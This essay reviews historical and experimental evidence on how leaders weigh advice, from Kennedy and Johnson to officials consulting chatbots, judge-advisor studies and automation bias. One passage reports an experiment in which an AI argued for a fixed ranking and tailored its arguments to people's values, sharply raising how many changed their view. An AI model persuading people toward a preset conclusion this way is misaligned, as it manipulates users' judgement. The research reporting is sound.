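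Kennedy had a preference within hours, and some of his advisers tried to change it. That evening Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, proposed a blockade as a middle course between attack and diplomacy. Three days later Kennedy favoured a blockade, and on 22 October he announced one. Advice very probably changed the outcome, since Kennedy had spoken of a strike as certain but ended up choosing an option that an adviser had proposed. It is harder to say how much of the change was due to the advisers, because Kennedy might have cooled towards the strike without them, and his preference may never have been as firm as it sounded on the first morning.

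Kennedy's advisers also disagreed with one another. According to the notes to a transcript published by the John F. Kennedy Library, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders agreed at a meeting on the afternoon of 16 October that the United States should attack all significant military targets in Cuba, not only the missiles. When Kennedy met the chiefs on 19 October, he had come to prefer a blockade, which they opposed. *LeMay and Kennedy Argue Over Cuban Missile Crisis* describes how General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force called a blockade too weak and told Kennedy that failing to invade would encourage the Soviets to move on Berlin. Kennedy kept to the blockade despite these objections.

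He had good reasons to hold that meeting even if he did not expect to change his mind. The chiefs commanded the forces that would enforce a blockade, and they could have complained to Congress if he had ignored them. But he may also have wanted to hear the best case against his plan. He could have been fairly open to advice on Tuesday and mainly seeking support by Friday, though the recordings are not enough to fully establish his motives.

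Without the tapes, historians would depend much more on what participants wrote later. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, recalls in his memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969) a general feeling early on that an air strike could be the only course. He says he passed the president a note comparing their planning with Japan's before Pearl Harbor. The historian Sheldon Stern, writing for the History News Network, says the recordings prove that the memoir is an unreliable account of the meetings. By 1969 readers knew that restraint had worked, so participants had an incentive to remember having favoured it.

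The John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962) begins with a warning that all transcripts are imperfect and that listeners can hear the same tape quite differently. Tapes also omit anything said away from a running recorder, such as a conversation in a corridor, and any decision the president kept to himself.

### Johnson and Vietnam, July 1965

In the summer of 1965, President Johnson had to decide whether to commit large American ground forces to South Vietnam. The historian John Prados writes in The VVA Veteran, a magazine for Vietnam veterans, that General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, asked for a total of 34 battalions and almost immediately raised the request to 44. Prados writes that Johnson had not yet decided to send the larger force and that the Pentagon had given him no concrete plan.

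By mid-July Johnson was leaning heavily towards escalation. On 17 July Cyrus Vance, the deputy defence secretary, cabled McNamara in Saigon that Johnson currently intended to go ahead with a 34-battalion plan. McNamara did not submit his formal recommendation until 20 July. According to Vassar College's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara's Memo to President Johnson*, he advised that American forces should reach about 175,000 that year, with perhaps 100,000 more early in 1966.

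In the summer of 1965, McNamara gave President Johnson three options in writing (*Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*): withdraw on the best terms available, hold on with about 75,000 troops, or expand. But he described withdrawal as cutting losses and warned that holding on would probably leave the American position weaker. A president who already preferred to expand would have found little there to make him reconsider.

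The advisers then met Johnson to discuss the recommendation. Part of the conversation recorded in the State Department's *Notes of Meeting* was about how to present the decision. McNamara wanted a statement to the American people within a week. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, suggested that civilians testify to Congress so that people would not think the military was making the decisions. Bundy proposed that Rusk follow the president's speech with a statement of "total unanimity". These were ways to win support and share responsibility. But the advisers were not unanimous. George Ball, Rusk's deputy, was still objecting at the same meeting, and warned that preparing the country for the decision was different from facing its realities.

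In *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops*, Johnson remembers the process as open, saying that at this stage "our consultations had only begun". He lists further meetings with the Joint Chiefs and outside advisers, and one at Camp David on 25 July. He announced the troop increase on 28 July.

Historians still disagree about whether this debate was genuine or staged. Vance's cable suggests it was staged, though the cable described a current intention, which could have changed. Johnson let Ball make his case, but Jost and colleagues note that he had already shut out his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, who had opposed escalation earlier that year. The number of meetings Johnson held doesn't settle the question, since a president who had already decided and wanted support would also have held many. It would help to know whether he ever told anyone what argument could stop him, but an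 account written afterwards to justify the war would not be reliable evidence of that.

The surviving documents may give a distorted picture of how presidents consult. The government historians who chose records for the official volumes tended to prefer dramatic events to routine business, and many papers from the Carter and Reagan years were still secret when Jost and his co-authors gathered theirs. Minutes are also summaries, and a note-taker who knows the outcome may record the winning argument at length but omit a passing doubt, which makes the president seem to have decided earlier than he did.

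### What officials say about consulting chatbots

Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, described his use of chatbots in an interview published on 3 August 2025. Danh (2025), in *AI in government?*, quotes him as saying he used them quite often, if only "for a second opinion". He gave examples of his questions: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" According to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*, he used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat, and a spokesman said no sensitive information went into them.

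Kristersson seems to have been describing consultations that began, at least some of the time, with a prior preference, because asking for a second opinion or whether to think the opposite makes sense only if you already have a view. His wording fits testing a plan better than looking for approval, since he asked for the contrary case. His question about what others had done could come from someone with no view at all. He gave no example of an answer that changed his mind, so his remarks don't show how the answers affected his decisions.

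Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, made a vaguer statement that attracted more attention. At a press event in October 2025, a reporter asked what questions he was putting to chatbots. In U.S. Forces Korea's *Maj. Gen. William D. "Hank" Taylor AUSA Media Roundtable Transcript* (2025), he replies that "chat and I" had become "really close lately". He says he has been working on how individuals make decisions, asking questions and trying to build models "to help all of us", and then mentions personal decisions that affect both himself and his organisation. Elsewhere in the session he describes using AI for weekly reports, logistics and intelligence.

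Press coverage made Taylor's answer sound more definite than it was. DefenseScoop reported that he was leaning on AI to help shape how he led. The Blaze wrote that he was using it to make decisions affecting the people under his command, though it later asked his headquarters to explain what he had meant. His answer doesn't name ChatGPT or describe a military decision he put to a chatbot. He appears to have asked how to make good decisions in general, which he could do without already preferring an option.

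Both men volunteered these accounts in public, where officials have reason to sound modern and careful. Neither was likely to admit asking a chatbot to approve something he had already ordered. Their remarks are good evidence that senior people consult these systems, but they don't reliably show why. Comparing dated chat logs with the dates of decisions would be much more informative.

### Which reasons apply to a machine

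A leader who ignores human advisers risks leaks and public criticism from them. He takes no such risk when he ignores a chatbot, which has no department to defend, no public following and no post to resign from, so its advice can influence him only through its content.

Of the reasons for consulting an adviser after deciding, learning how to carry out the decision applies most easily to AI. An officer who has chosen a target can ask for munitions, routes and timings, and the answers can be useful even if the software has no standing of its own. Leaders can also use AI to test a plan, and privacy may even help, because a commander can ask how his attack might fail without looking hesitant in front of his staff. The value of the test then depends on whether the system will criticize a plan that the user evidently likes.

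Leaders cannot win an AI's support as they can a colleague's, because it has none to give, although its output may help them persuade people who do. Sharing blame with an AI is also harder than sharing it with human advisers. Rusk's statement of unanimity would have tied his reputation to the war, and he would have had to defend it before Congress. Software has no reputation to lose and cannot answer to Congress. Kristersson's admission brought him criticism, which suggests that consulting a commercial chatbot does little to protect an elected leader from blame. An official military system may offer more protection, because an officer who followed its recommendation could say that he had used the tool his superiors gave him.

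A machine can also help a leader build a record, perhaps too easily. An official system may log each exchange, but a leader with access to several chatbots could ask the same question five times and file the answer he liked best, whereas five human advisers would remember what they had said. Taylor's remark about closeness suggests that leaders can get comfort from a machine too. A commentary in the Small Wars Journal responded to his remark by warning that AI does not replace a commander's staff or therapist.

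Leaders who can seek advice privately might ask earlier, while their minds are more open. Kennedy could not have asked his chiefs whether to abandon the air strike without revealing that he was wavering. A leader can explore an idea with a chatbot before anyone knows he is considering it, and drop it without embarrassment.

Private consultation also gives the leader more control over the conversation. In the study of presidents, the link between a president's own hawkishness and his decisions was stronger in informal meetings than in formal ones. The researchers think this may be because presidents have more control over informal meetings. A leader using a chatbot has even more control, since he chooses the question and decides when to stop. If the pattern holds for AI, a leader's own leanings will influence his decisions more when he consults an AI than when he attends a National Security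 Council meeting.

Human advisers can also raise points a leader has not asked about, as Stevenson did when he saw the photographs. If Kennedy had asked a chatbot only how many aircraft the strike would need, it could have given him an accurate number without questioning the rest of his plan.

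## How much advice moves a person who already has a view

Historians seldom know exactly what a leader thought before meeting his advisers, so they can seldom tell how much the advice changed his mind. Psychologists avoid this problem by asking people for their view first. In the typical experiment, people make an estimate, hear someone else's, and then move a little over a third of the way towards it. They move less when they know the subject well and more when the adviser sounds like an expert. People who see the advice before giving a view of their own tend to agree with it more often.

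### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard design is the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, called the judge, makes a first estimate, receives an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The adviser can be another person, the average of a group or a computer program, and many experimenters pay judges for accuracy. Comparing the estimates gives the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

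weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an intelligence officer puts the chance of an attack tomorrow at 60%. Her adviser says 20%, and she settles on 45%. She has moved 15 of the 40 points between them, so the weight she gave his advice is (45 − 60) / (20 − 60), or 0.375. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted his estimate.

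The formula breaks down in some cases. In each row below, the officer's first estimate is again 60%.

| Advice | Final estimate | Weight | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Undefined | The adviser agrees, so the formula divides zero by zero. |
| 59% | 57% | 3 | The gap is so small that a minor change looks enormous. |
| 20% | 15% | 1.125 | The officer overshoots the advice. |
| 20% | 70% | −0.25 | The officer moves away from the advice. |

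Researchers usually count a negative weight as 0 and a weight above 1 as 1. Typically, under 5% of answers fall outside that range. Still, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, point out that this practice raises the average, because an officer who moved away from the advice is counted as having ignored it.

Choices between options are a bigger difficulty for military use, because a change from "strike" to "wait" can't be measured as a distance. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs, keeps the three stages but asks for a yes-or-no prediction and a confidence rating on a seven-point scale, both before and after the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two measures for such choices. The first is how often people switched when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. The second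 is how often they kept their answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. An ideal user would score 1 on both. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 and 0, and someone who always keeps their first answer scores 0 and 1. Both measures require a known right answer, which a commander choosing between two flanks does not have even after the battle.

### How far people move

Bailey's team combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, judges moved 39% of the way to the advice. The strongest influence the team found was how good the experimenters' description made the adviser sound. Judges moved 32% of the way when the description suggested a poor adviser, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested a good one. The judge's age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

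The 32% may matter more for automation bias than the 48%. People who had reason to think an adviser was poor still moved almost a third of the way towards the adviser's answer, nearly as far as they moved for an adviser they knew nothing about. The meta-analysis is inconsistent about whether poor and unknown advisers differ in influence. Its regression finds a significant gap, but its discussion treats the two as equal. Either way, warning officers that a system is unreliable will probably reduce its influence only a little.

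When judges knew nothing about the adviser's quality, the type of question also mattered. They moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as a stock forecast. Predicting whether an enemy will attack tomorrow is closer to a stock forecast, so the overall average may understate how far advice moves an intelligence officer. But the team also found signs that studies in which advice had little effect had gone unpublished, which would make all these figures somewhat too high.

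The weight people give advice also varies widely from one answer to the next, which an average does not show. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to date 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. He then showed them another student's answer to each question and let them revise their own. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.27. But in 58% of the answers the weight was about 0.3 or less, meaning the student kept close to the original date, and in 22% it was about 0.7 or more, meaning the student moved most of the way to the adviser's. Only a fifth of the answers fell near the middle.

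Yaniv's students gave advice too little weight. Their advisers were slightly more accurate than they were, yet 28 of the 30 students gave the advice less than half the weight on average. Yaniv calculated that the best average weight would have been 0.44. Hearing the advice still cut the students' average error from 56 years to 45, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have cut it by only another 3% to 6%.

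Simple arithmetic shows why, and when discounting becomes expensive. Take an officer whose estimates are typically 10 points off, and an adviser whose errors are independent of hers. If neither leans consistently high or low, the square of her typical error after giving the advice a weight of w is:

(1 − w)² × (her typical error)² + w² × (the adviser's typical error)²

If the adviser is also typically 10 points off, the best weight is 0.5, which reduces her error to 7.1 points. Yaniv's average weight of 0.27 reduces it to 7.8, which is nearly as good. But if the adviser is typically only 5 points off, the best weight is 0.8, which reduces her error to 4.5 points, while a weight of 0.27 leaves it at 7.4. Discounting advice therefore does little harm when the adviser is a colleague of equal skill, but loses most of the possible benefit when the adviser is much better. Even the weight of 0.48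 that people give to apparent experts would leave her error at 5.7.

### Why people hold back

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's, so their own view seems better supported even when it is not. If he is right, people who know more should discount advice more, because they can recall more in favour of their own answer. As this predicts, the students whose first answers were more accurate gave the advice a weight of 0.20, and the others gave it 0.33. In a later experiment, students gave more weight to advice that pointed towards the truth than to advice that pointed away from it, presumably because they could remember something that supported the better advice.

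This account suggests that advisers can remedy the problem by giving their reasons. But *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that a chatbot's advice swayed people whether or not it came with an argument. Moral dilemmas may be a special case, since people can often supply the arguments themselves.

In 2018 Trouche and colleagues more directly challenged the idea that people favour their own opinions because they remember the reasons for them. They asked people for an opinion, then on some questions secretly swapped the labels on the participant's answer and the adviser's. Anyone relying on remembered reasons should have favoured the answer labelled as advice, because they had reasoned their way to it, but participants favoured whichever answer they believed was theirs.

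The swap is also hard to explain by anchoring. If people stay too close to the first figure they consider, they should have stuck to the one now labelled as the adviser's. Anchoring also implies that people will usually shift a little and stop too soon, but many people do not shift at all. It may still explain part of the discounting, particularly when people can see their earlier figure on screen while they revise it, as Yaniv's participants could.

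People may also discount advice because they think they are better than their advisers. Yaniv doubts this, because a general belief in one's own superiority would not make people discount advice less when they know less. His numbers do fit a milder version, in which his students adjusted for how much they knew but started from too high an opinion of their own judgement, and so gave 27% of the weight to advisers who were slightly more accurate than they were. The label swap also fits, since people who think well of their own judgement will defend any answer they take to be their own.

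None of the three explanations accounts for everything, and more than one may apply. Even if a military system shows its reasoning, someone who disagrees may still not consider its advice.

Yaniv's students also never had to justify their first answers to anyone. They typed them privately into a computer and earned money for accuracy. A commander who changed a plan he had already briefed to his superiors would have to admit in public that he had been wrong. If people discount advice this much when only a small bonus is at stake, commanders with a reputation to protect may well discount it more.

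### The distance between the view and the advice

A commander needs advice most when it is far from what he thinks. Yaniv gave 48 students advice that differed from their first estimates by an average of 24, 50 or 94 years.

| Students | Near advice | Intermediate | Far advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less knowledgeable | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Students who knew the subject gave advice about half as much weight when it was far from their own estimates, while those who did not know the subject weighted it the same regardless of distance. The knowledgeable students' caution was sensible up to a point, because advice far from a well-informed estimate is more likely to be wrong. Advice reduced their errors by only 6%, compared with 27% for the other group.

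Distant advice can change an estimate more than close advice does, even when people give it less weight. Moving 17% of the way across a gap of 94 years is a shift of about 16 years, while moving 33% of the way across 24 years is a shift of about 8. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) also found that people changed their estimates more when the advice was further away. They ran six experiments on distances between cities, calories in food and historical dates. A computer generated the advice by raising or lowering each person's own estimate by a set percentage, from 5% up to 150% in some of the experiments.

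Their experiments also showed that advice very close to a person's estimate gets little weight too, which Yaniv could not have noticed because he tested only three distances. Across the six experiments, the weight rose with distance, peaked when the advice was about 64% away from the estimate, and then declined slightly. The decline was statistically clear in only three of the six.

People mostly kept their estimate when the advice was very close to it, doing so about 80% of the time for the closest advice in the first experiment. Their confidence rose, though, so they had not ignored the advice. Advice more than 35% to 40% away from their estimate did not change their confidence. The rise in confidence after close advice resembles a result from the diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, in which people became surer of their choice when the computer voice agreed with them.

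If an officer thinks 500 troops are defending a town and a system estimates 525, she will probably keep her estimate at 500 and become more confident in it. Schultze and colleagues note that this added confidence is justified only if the two estimates are independent and neither is badly biased. A military system may well draw on the same reports the officer has read, or on a database entry she wrote herself. Its estimate would then give her almost no new information. Because her own estimate did not change, the advice would be recorded as having a weight of 0, which would not show that it had made her more certain.

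In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and rank them again. The data supported several rankings, so no single ranking was correct. People who began further from the AI's ranking moved more towards it but judged its advice less correct. Some of that difference in movement is inevitable, because people who start closer to the AI's ranking have less room to move towards it. Still, a commander who says the system is wrong may have shifted towards its advice.

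In the same experiment, the share of participants who changed their ranking rose from 35% to 59% when the AI fitted its arguments to their circumstances and values, though the recommendation and the evidence were the same. Participants did not rate this version as more correct or more trustworthy. Matching the AI's manner of speaking to their personality had no reliable effect on their rankings.

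### Confidence and power

Confident people generally give advice less weight, which is a fault only if their confidence is unearned. In Yaniv's experiments, the students who discounted advice most were also the most accurate to begin with. Discounting advice is dangerous when confidence comes from something other than knowledge, which could be rank.

In 2011, See and colleagues studied how power affects advice-taking. They surveyed working professionals, whose coworkers rated how readily they took advice, and ran three advice-taking tasks. In two of the tasks, they made some participants feel more powerful than others. People with more power took less advice, partly because they were more confident in their own judgement. In the last task, the more powerful participants also gave less accurate final answers.

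A general has earned some of his confidence through experience, unlike a student whom an experimenter has made to feel powerful. The effects of rank and knowledge are therefore hard to separate in a real headquarters. But power would matter even if it changed confidence only slightly, because the person with the most authority to act on advice would be the one least inclined to take it. For example, a junior analyst might give a system's estimate a weight of 0.5, and her commander might then give her revised estimate a weight of 0.2. If all three started from separate estimates, the system's would have a weight of 0.1 in the commander's conclusion.

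### Human and machine advisers

Two well-known findings seem to contradict each other. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it outperformed humans overall. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported that ordinary people gave more weight to numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

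Both results can be right, because the people who rejected the algorithm had watched it fail, while those who preferred it had seen no record of its errors. Logg's team also found that experienced professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made the forecasters less accurate. Military staff could fall into either group, since an officer using a system for the first time resembles Logg's lay participants, and an analyst who has seen it mistake a tractor for a missile launcher resembles Dietvorst's.

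Recent work suggests that the label alone matters less than either finding implied. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* cites growing evidence that people use advice to the same extent whether the adviser is human or artificial. Rahman and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on the advice.

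*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found a similar split between opinion and behaviour, but in the other direction. Participants decided how much real money to donate after talking to a language model, talking to another person or getting no advice. They preferred the model's advice, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Since the human adviser made no difference either, the result is better evidence about how hard charitable decisions are to change than about trust in AI.

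The same experiment shows how hard it has become to test the label's effect. Everyone who talked to the language model knew that it was one, but only 64% of those advised by a person believed they were talking to a person. The donation results stayed the same when the researchers excluded those who did not believe this. Future experiments that compare "human" with "AI" advice in text will have the same problem, and those that do not check what participants believed may underestimate the difference.

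A system's known record probably matters more to an officer than whether the adviser is a machine. That would fit the meta-analysis, where apparent quality had the most influence, and the aversion people show after seeing a system make a mistake. It also means that a system can lose influence for bad reasons, since people can remember one striking error and forget many routine successes.

### When the advice comes first

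Judge-advisor experiments use the judgement-first order, in which people record a judgement before seeing the advice. In the advice-first order, people see the advice before forming a judgement. Without a first estimate, researchers cannot calculate the weight of advice, so they compare how often people in each group agree with the adviser and how often those people are right.

In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who had to record provisional findings before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording findings first did not make them take longer. The group was small, but they were professionals working in their own field, so they resemble intelligence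 analysts more closely than students guessing dates do.

Whether agreeing less with a machine makes a person more accurate depends on who is right when they differ. Suppose an analyst and a machine, working separately, would disagree about 30 of 100 images. The analyst adopts the machine's answer in 40% of those cases if she commits to her own answer first, and in 80% if she sees the machine's answer first. She cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. These invented figures give the following numbers of correct answers among the 30.

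| Order | Machine right in 20, analyst in 10 | Machine right in 10, analyst in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement first | 14 | 16 |
| Advice first | 18 | 12 |

Forming a view first makes the analyst less likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. If she commits first, she gets four fewer answers correct with the better machine and four more with the worse one. She could do well with both only if she switched more often when the machine was right than when it was wrong. People seem to have a limited ability to do this. In Yaniv's last experiment, the knowledgeable students gave advice at an intermediate distance from their own estimates a weight of 0.33 when it pointed towards the truth and 0.23 when it pointed away.

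The order in which people read information before deciding also matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report an online experiment in which 278 people rated four products from their descriptions. They then saw an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, in one order or the other, and rated each product again after each source. The AI summary had more influence when people saw it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second.

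Everyone in that experiment gave a first rating before seeing any AI output, so it does not compare people who judged first with people who saw the advice first. It more closely resembles the choice of a staff officer who has a rough impression and must open either the summary or the reports. If the result carries over, an officer who reads the reports first will be less swayed by the summary. Officers may not notice the difference. Wang and colleagues found that participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more.

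People who have no view of their own on a question may rely on their attitude to machines instead. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. They saw the suggestions from the start, rather than after reaching their own answer. Their attitude to AI, measured a week or more earlier, was the best predictor of how well they did. Sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts did. Participants also accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the right figure for any they rejected. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect.

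Time pressure probably makes it matter more whether the advice or the person's own opinion comes first. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people anchored more strongly on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. Accepting a suggestion is much faster than checking it. But when Trouche's team put people under time pressure after they had given an opinion, those people favoured their own answer as much as before. Haste may therefore push people towards whichever answer came first. An air-defence officer with 20 seconds to decide would tend to accept the machine's classification if he saw it before making his own, and to keep his own if he had already made one.

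This is an inference from two experiments, and a single experiment that varied both the order and the time limit would test it better. The effect on accuracy would again depend on the quality of the first answer. A hurried officer with a good system may do better by accepting its answer than by forming a poor one of his own and sticking to it.

### People who would have had no view

The judge-advisor experiment requires everyone to make a first estimate, so it cannot show how many people would have formed one unprompted. A student who has never wondered when the Suez Canal opened must still type a year, and the formula treats that guess the same as a historian's considered answer. The low weights therefore describe people who had to form a view because the experimenter asked for one.

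Some people would rather not answer, and AI advice makes them less likely to decline. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 843 participants who could decline to judge. Those who received AI advice declined about 30 percentage points less often and were 11 to 17 points less accurate, depending on the stakes. In a judge-advisor experiment, people who would rather not answer would have had to give a number first, and some would then have defended it. Without that requirement or the AI's answer, they might have said they did not know.

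An AI's influence in practice depends heavily on how many of the people consulting it have no view of their own. Suppose officers who have a view give the system's estimate a weight of 0.35, and officers who have none adopt the estimate, giving it a weight of 1. If 10 officers in 100 have no view, the average weight is about 0.42. If 40 have none, it is 0.61. An experiment that made all 100 write down an estimate first might yield 0.35 in both cases.

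The standard experiment also provides little information about people who choose to ask for advice. Bailey and colleagues found no difference between optional and imposed advice, but fewer than 5% of the studies they combined looked at whether advice was optional. With so little evidence, they could easily have missed a real difference.

Participants also differ from a commander who has already decided, because they know from the start that advice is coming and that they may revise their answer. Some experimenters have instead told participants that advice was unlikely. When advice came immediately after each question, participants gave unexpected advice two to five percentage points less weight than expected advice. When they answered all the questions before seeing any advice, expecting it made no difference. But even the surprised participants could revise their answer simply by changing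 a number on a screen, whereas a commander who changes his mind after giving the order has to recall the troops.

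## How people come to follow a machine against the evidence

In most judge-advisor experiments, people have only their own knowledge and the adviser's figure to go on. A radar operator or a doctor using decision-support software can usually check other evidence, such as a second instrument or the scan itself. Automation bias occurs when people rely on the software's output instead of looking at that evidence.

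Suppose software flags rocket launchers in drone images for an analyst. In her first week she opens every flagged image. The flags are nearly always right, so by the second month she opens one in ten and spends the time saved on other work. When the software mistakes a farm trailer for a launcher, she may pass the flag on without opening the image. Or she may open it, notice that the object looks like a trailer, and assume the software has picked up something she cannot see.

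In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish weak automation bias, in which people negligently fail to consult contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of that evidence but defer to the machine. The two forms need different remedies. Software that automatically opened an image contradicting the machine would help an analyst who would otherwise never look at it, but would do little for one who looks and doubts her own reading of it.

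### The flight simulator experiments

In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared the same cockpit tasks with and without an automated aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, 80 students each flew eight short flights on a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail and said that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

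| What the aid did | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt (88 events) | Responded correctly to 83.0 | Responded correctly to 71.9 |
| Stayed silent (6 events) | Missed 2.44 (41%) | Missed 0.18 (3%) |
| Gave a wrong instruction (6 events) | Followed 3.92 (65%) | Received no instruction |

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it got about 89 of the 100 events right, and those without it got about 84. These averages imply that the benefit would have vanished if the aid had failed on about one event in five and the students had relied on it just as much. But this comparison counts every event equally, and one wrong missile launch can outweigh many correct ones.

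The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so exaggerated faith in it does not explain their errors. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map, which suggests that they had stopped watching them.

To find out whether people fail to check the evidence or check it and disregard it, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which an aircraft's computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times, and each time they were told how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They mostly followed whichever was more reliable and showed no overall preference for the computer. Since the bias disappeared when the contrary evidence and its reliability were in front of them, Skitka concluded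 that the simulator students had followed wrong instructions mainly because they did not check.

In a similar scenario about a nuclear reactor, students tended to follow whichever source recommended an emergency shutdown, whether it was the computer or the gauges, and more so when inaction could endanger the public. A warning of an incoming attack also calls for action when inaction could be dangerous, so a crew that fires on a false warning may be acting on fear of doing nothing as well as on trust in the machine. However, the students made their choices on paper with no other task to attend to, and they were given a reliability figure for every gauge, which people in a headquarters do not get.

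Professional pilots made the same kind of error. In a 1992 study described by Jovchevski and colleagues, Mosier and her co-authors simulated an engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of the pilots using it did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. In another simulation, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, but afterwards said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not justify doing so.

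Pilots may also have believed that they had checked the instruments. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, found that airline pilots tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. These false memories may have formed while the pilots were deciding, or only when they had to explain their decisions. Either way, an operator who says after an accident that the instruments confirmed the warning may sincerely believe it even though it is false.

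Skitka tested 144 students, alone or in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors as the individuals. Neither telling students that they must verify each instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to the display made a difference. Students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed as many events when the aid was silent.

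### Workload, checking and a good record

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. Decision support usually improved performance, but wrong advice made an incorrect decision 26% more likely. If doctors working alone misjudged 30 cases in 100, wrong advice would raise that to about 38. According to the review, workload, task complexity and time pressure make people more prone to the bias.

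Overload cannot fully explain automation bias. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested people who prescribed drugs with software alerts. Wrong alerts led to commission errors in about 52% to 66% of cases, and neither more complex prescriptions nor interruptions made a difference. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading a scan for signs of cancer.

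Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, recorded whether people opened the drug references available to them. Fewer did so when the software was wrong than when they had no software, and those who spent less time on the references made more omission and commission errors. The people who made omission errors had a lower mental load than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if overload caused the errors. They seem to have put in too little effort because the software appeared to be doing the work. Giving a staff officer more time will therefore help only if he spends it checking the evidence.

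According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. Doctors reportedly defer most when the machine classes a case as normal. The military equivalent would be an operator trusting an air-defence display that shows no threats late on a quiet night.

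Checking less is partly reasonable, since someone who checks a system that errs once in 100 cases will on average look at 100 outputs to find one mistake. An accurate system that nobody checks can also let through fewer errors than a less accurate one that people do check. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and its users catch half the mistakes, errors get through in 5% of cases, compared with 2% for an unchecked system that is wrong in 2% of cases. But the more accurate system may get worse when conditions change, such as when an enemy starts using decoys, and by then its users have lost the habit of checking.

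### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Beside each scan, the radiologists saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

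| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well, so a supervisor who saw only those cases could not have told who was reading the scans independently. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though still less than half the time.

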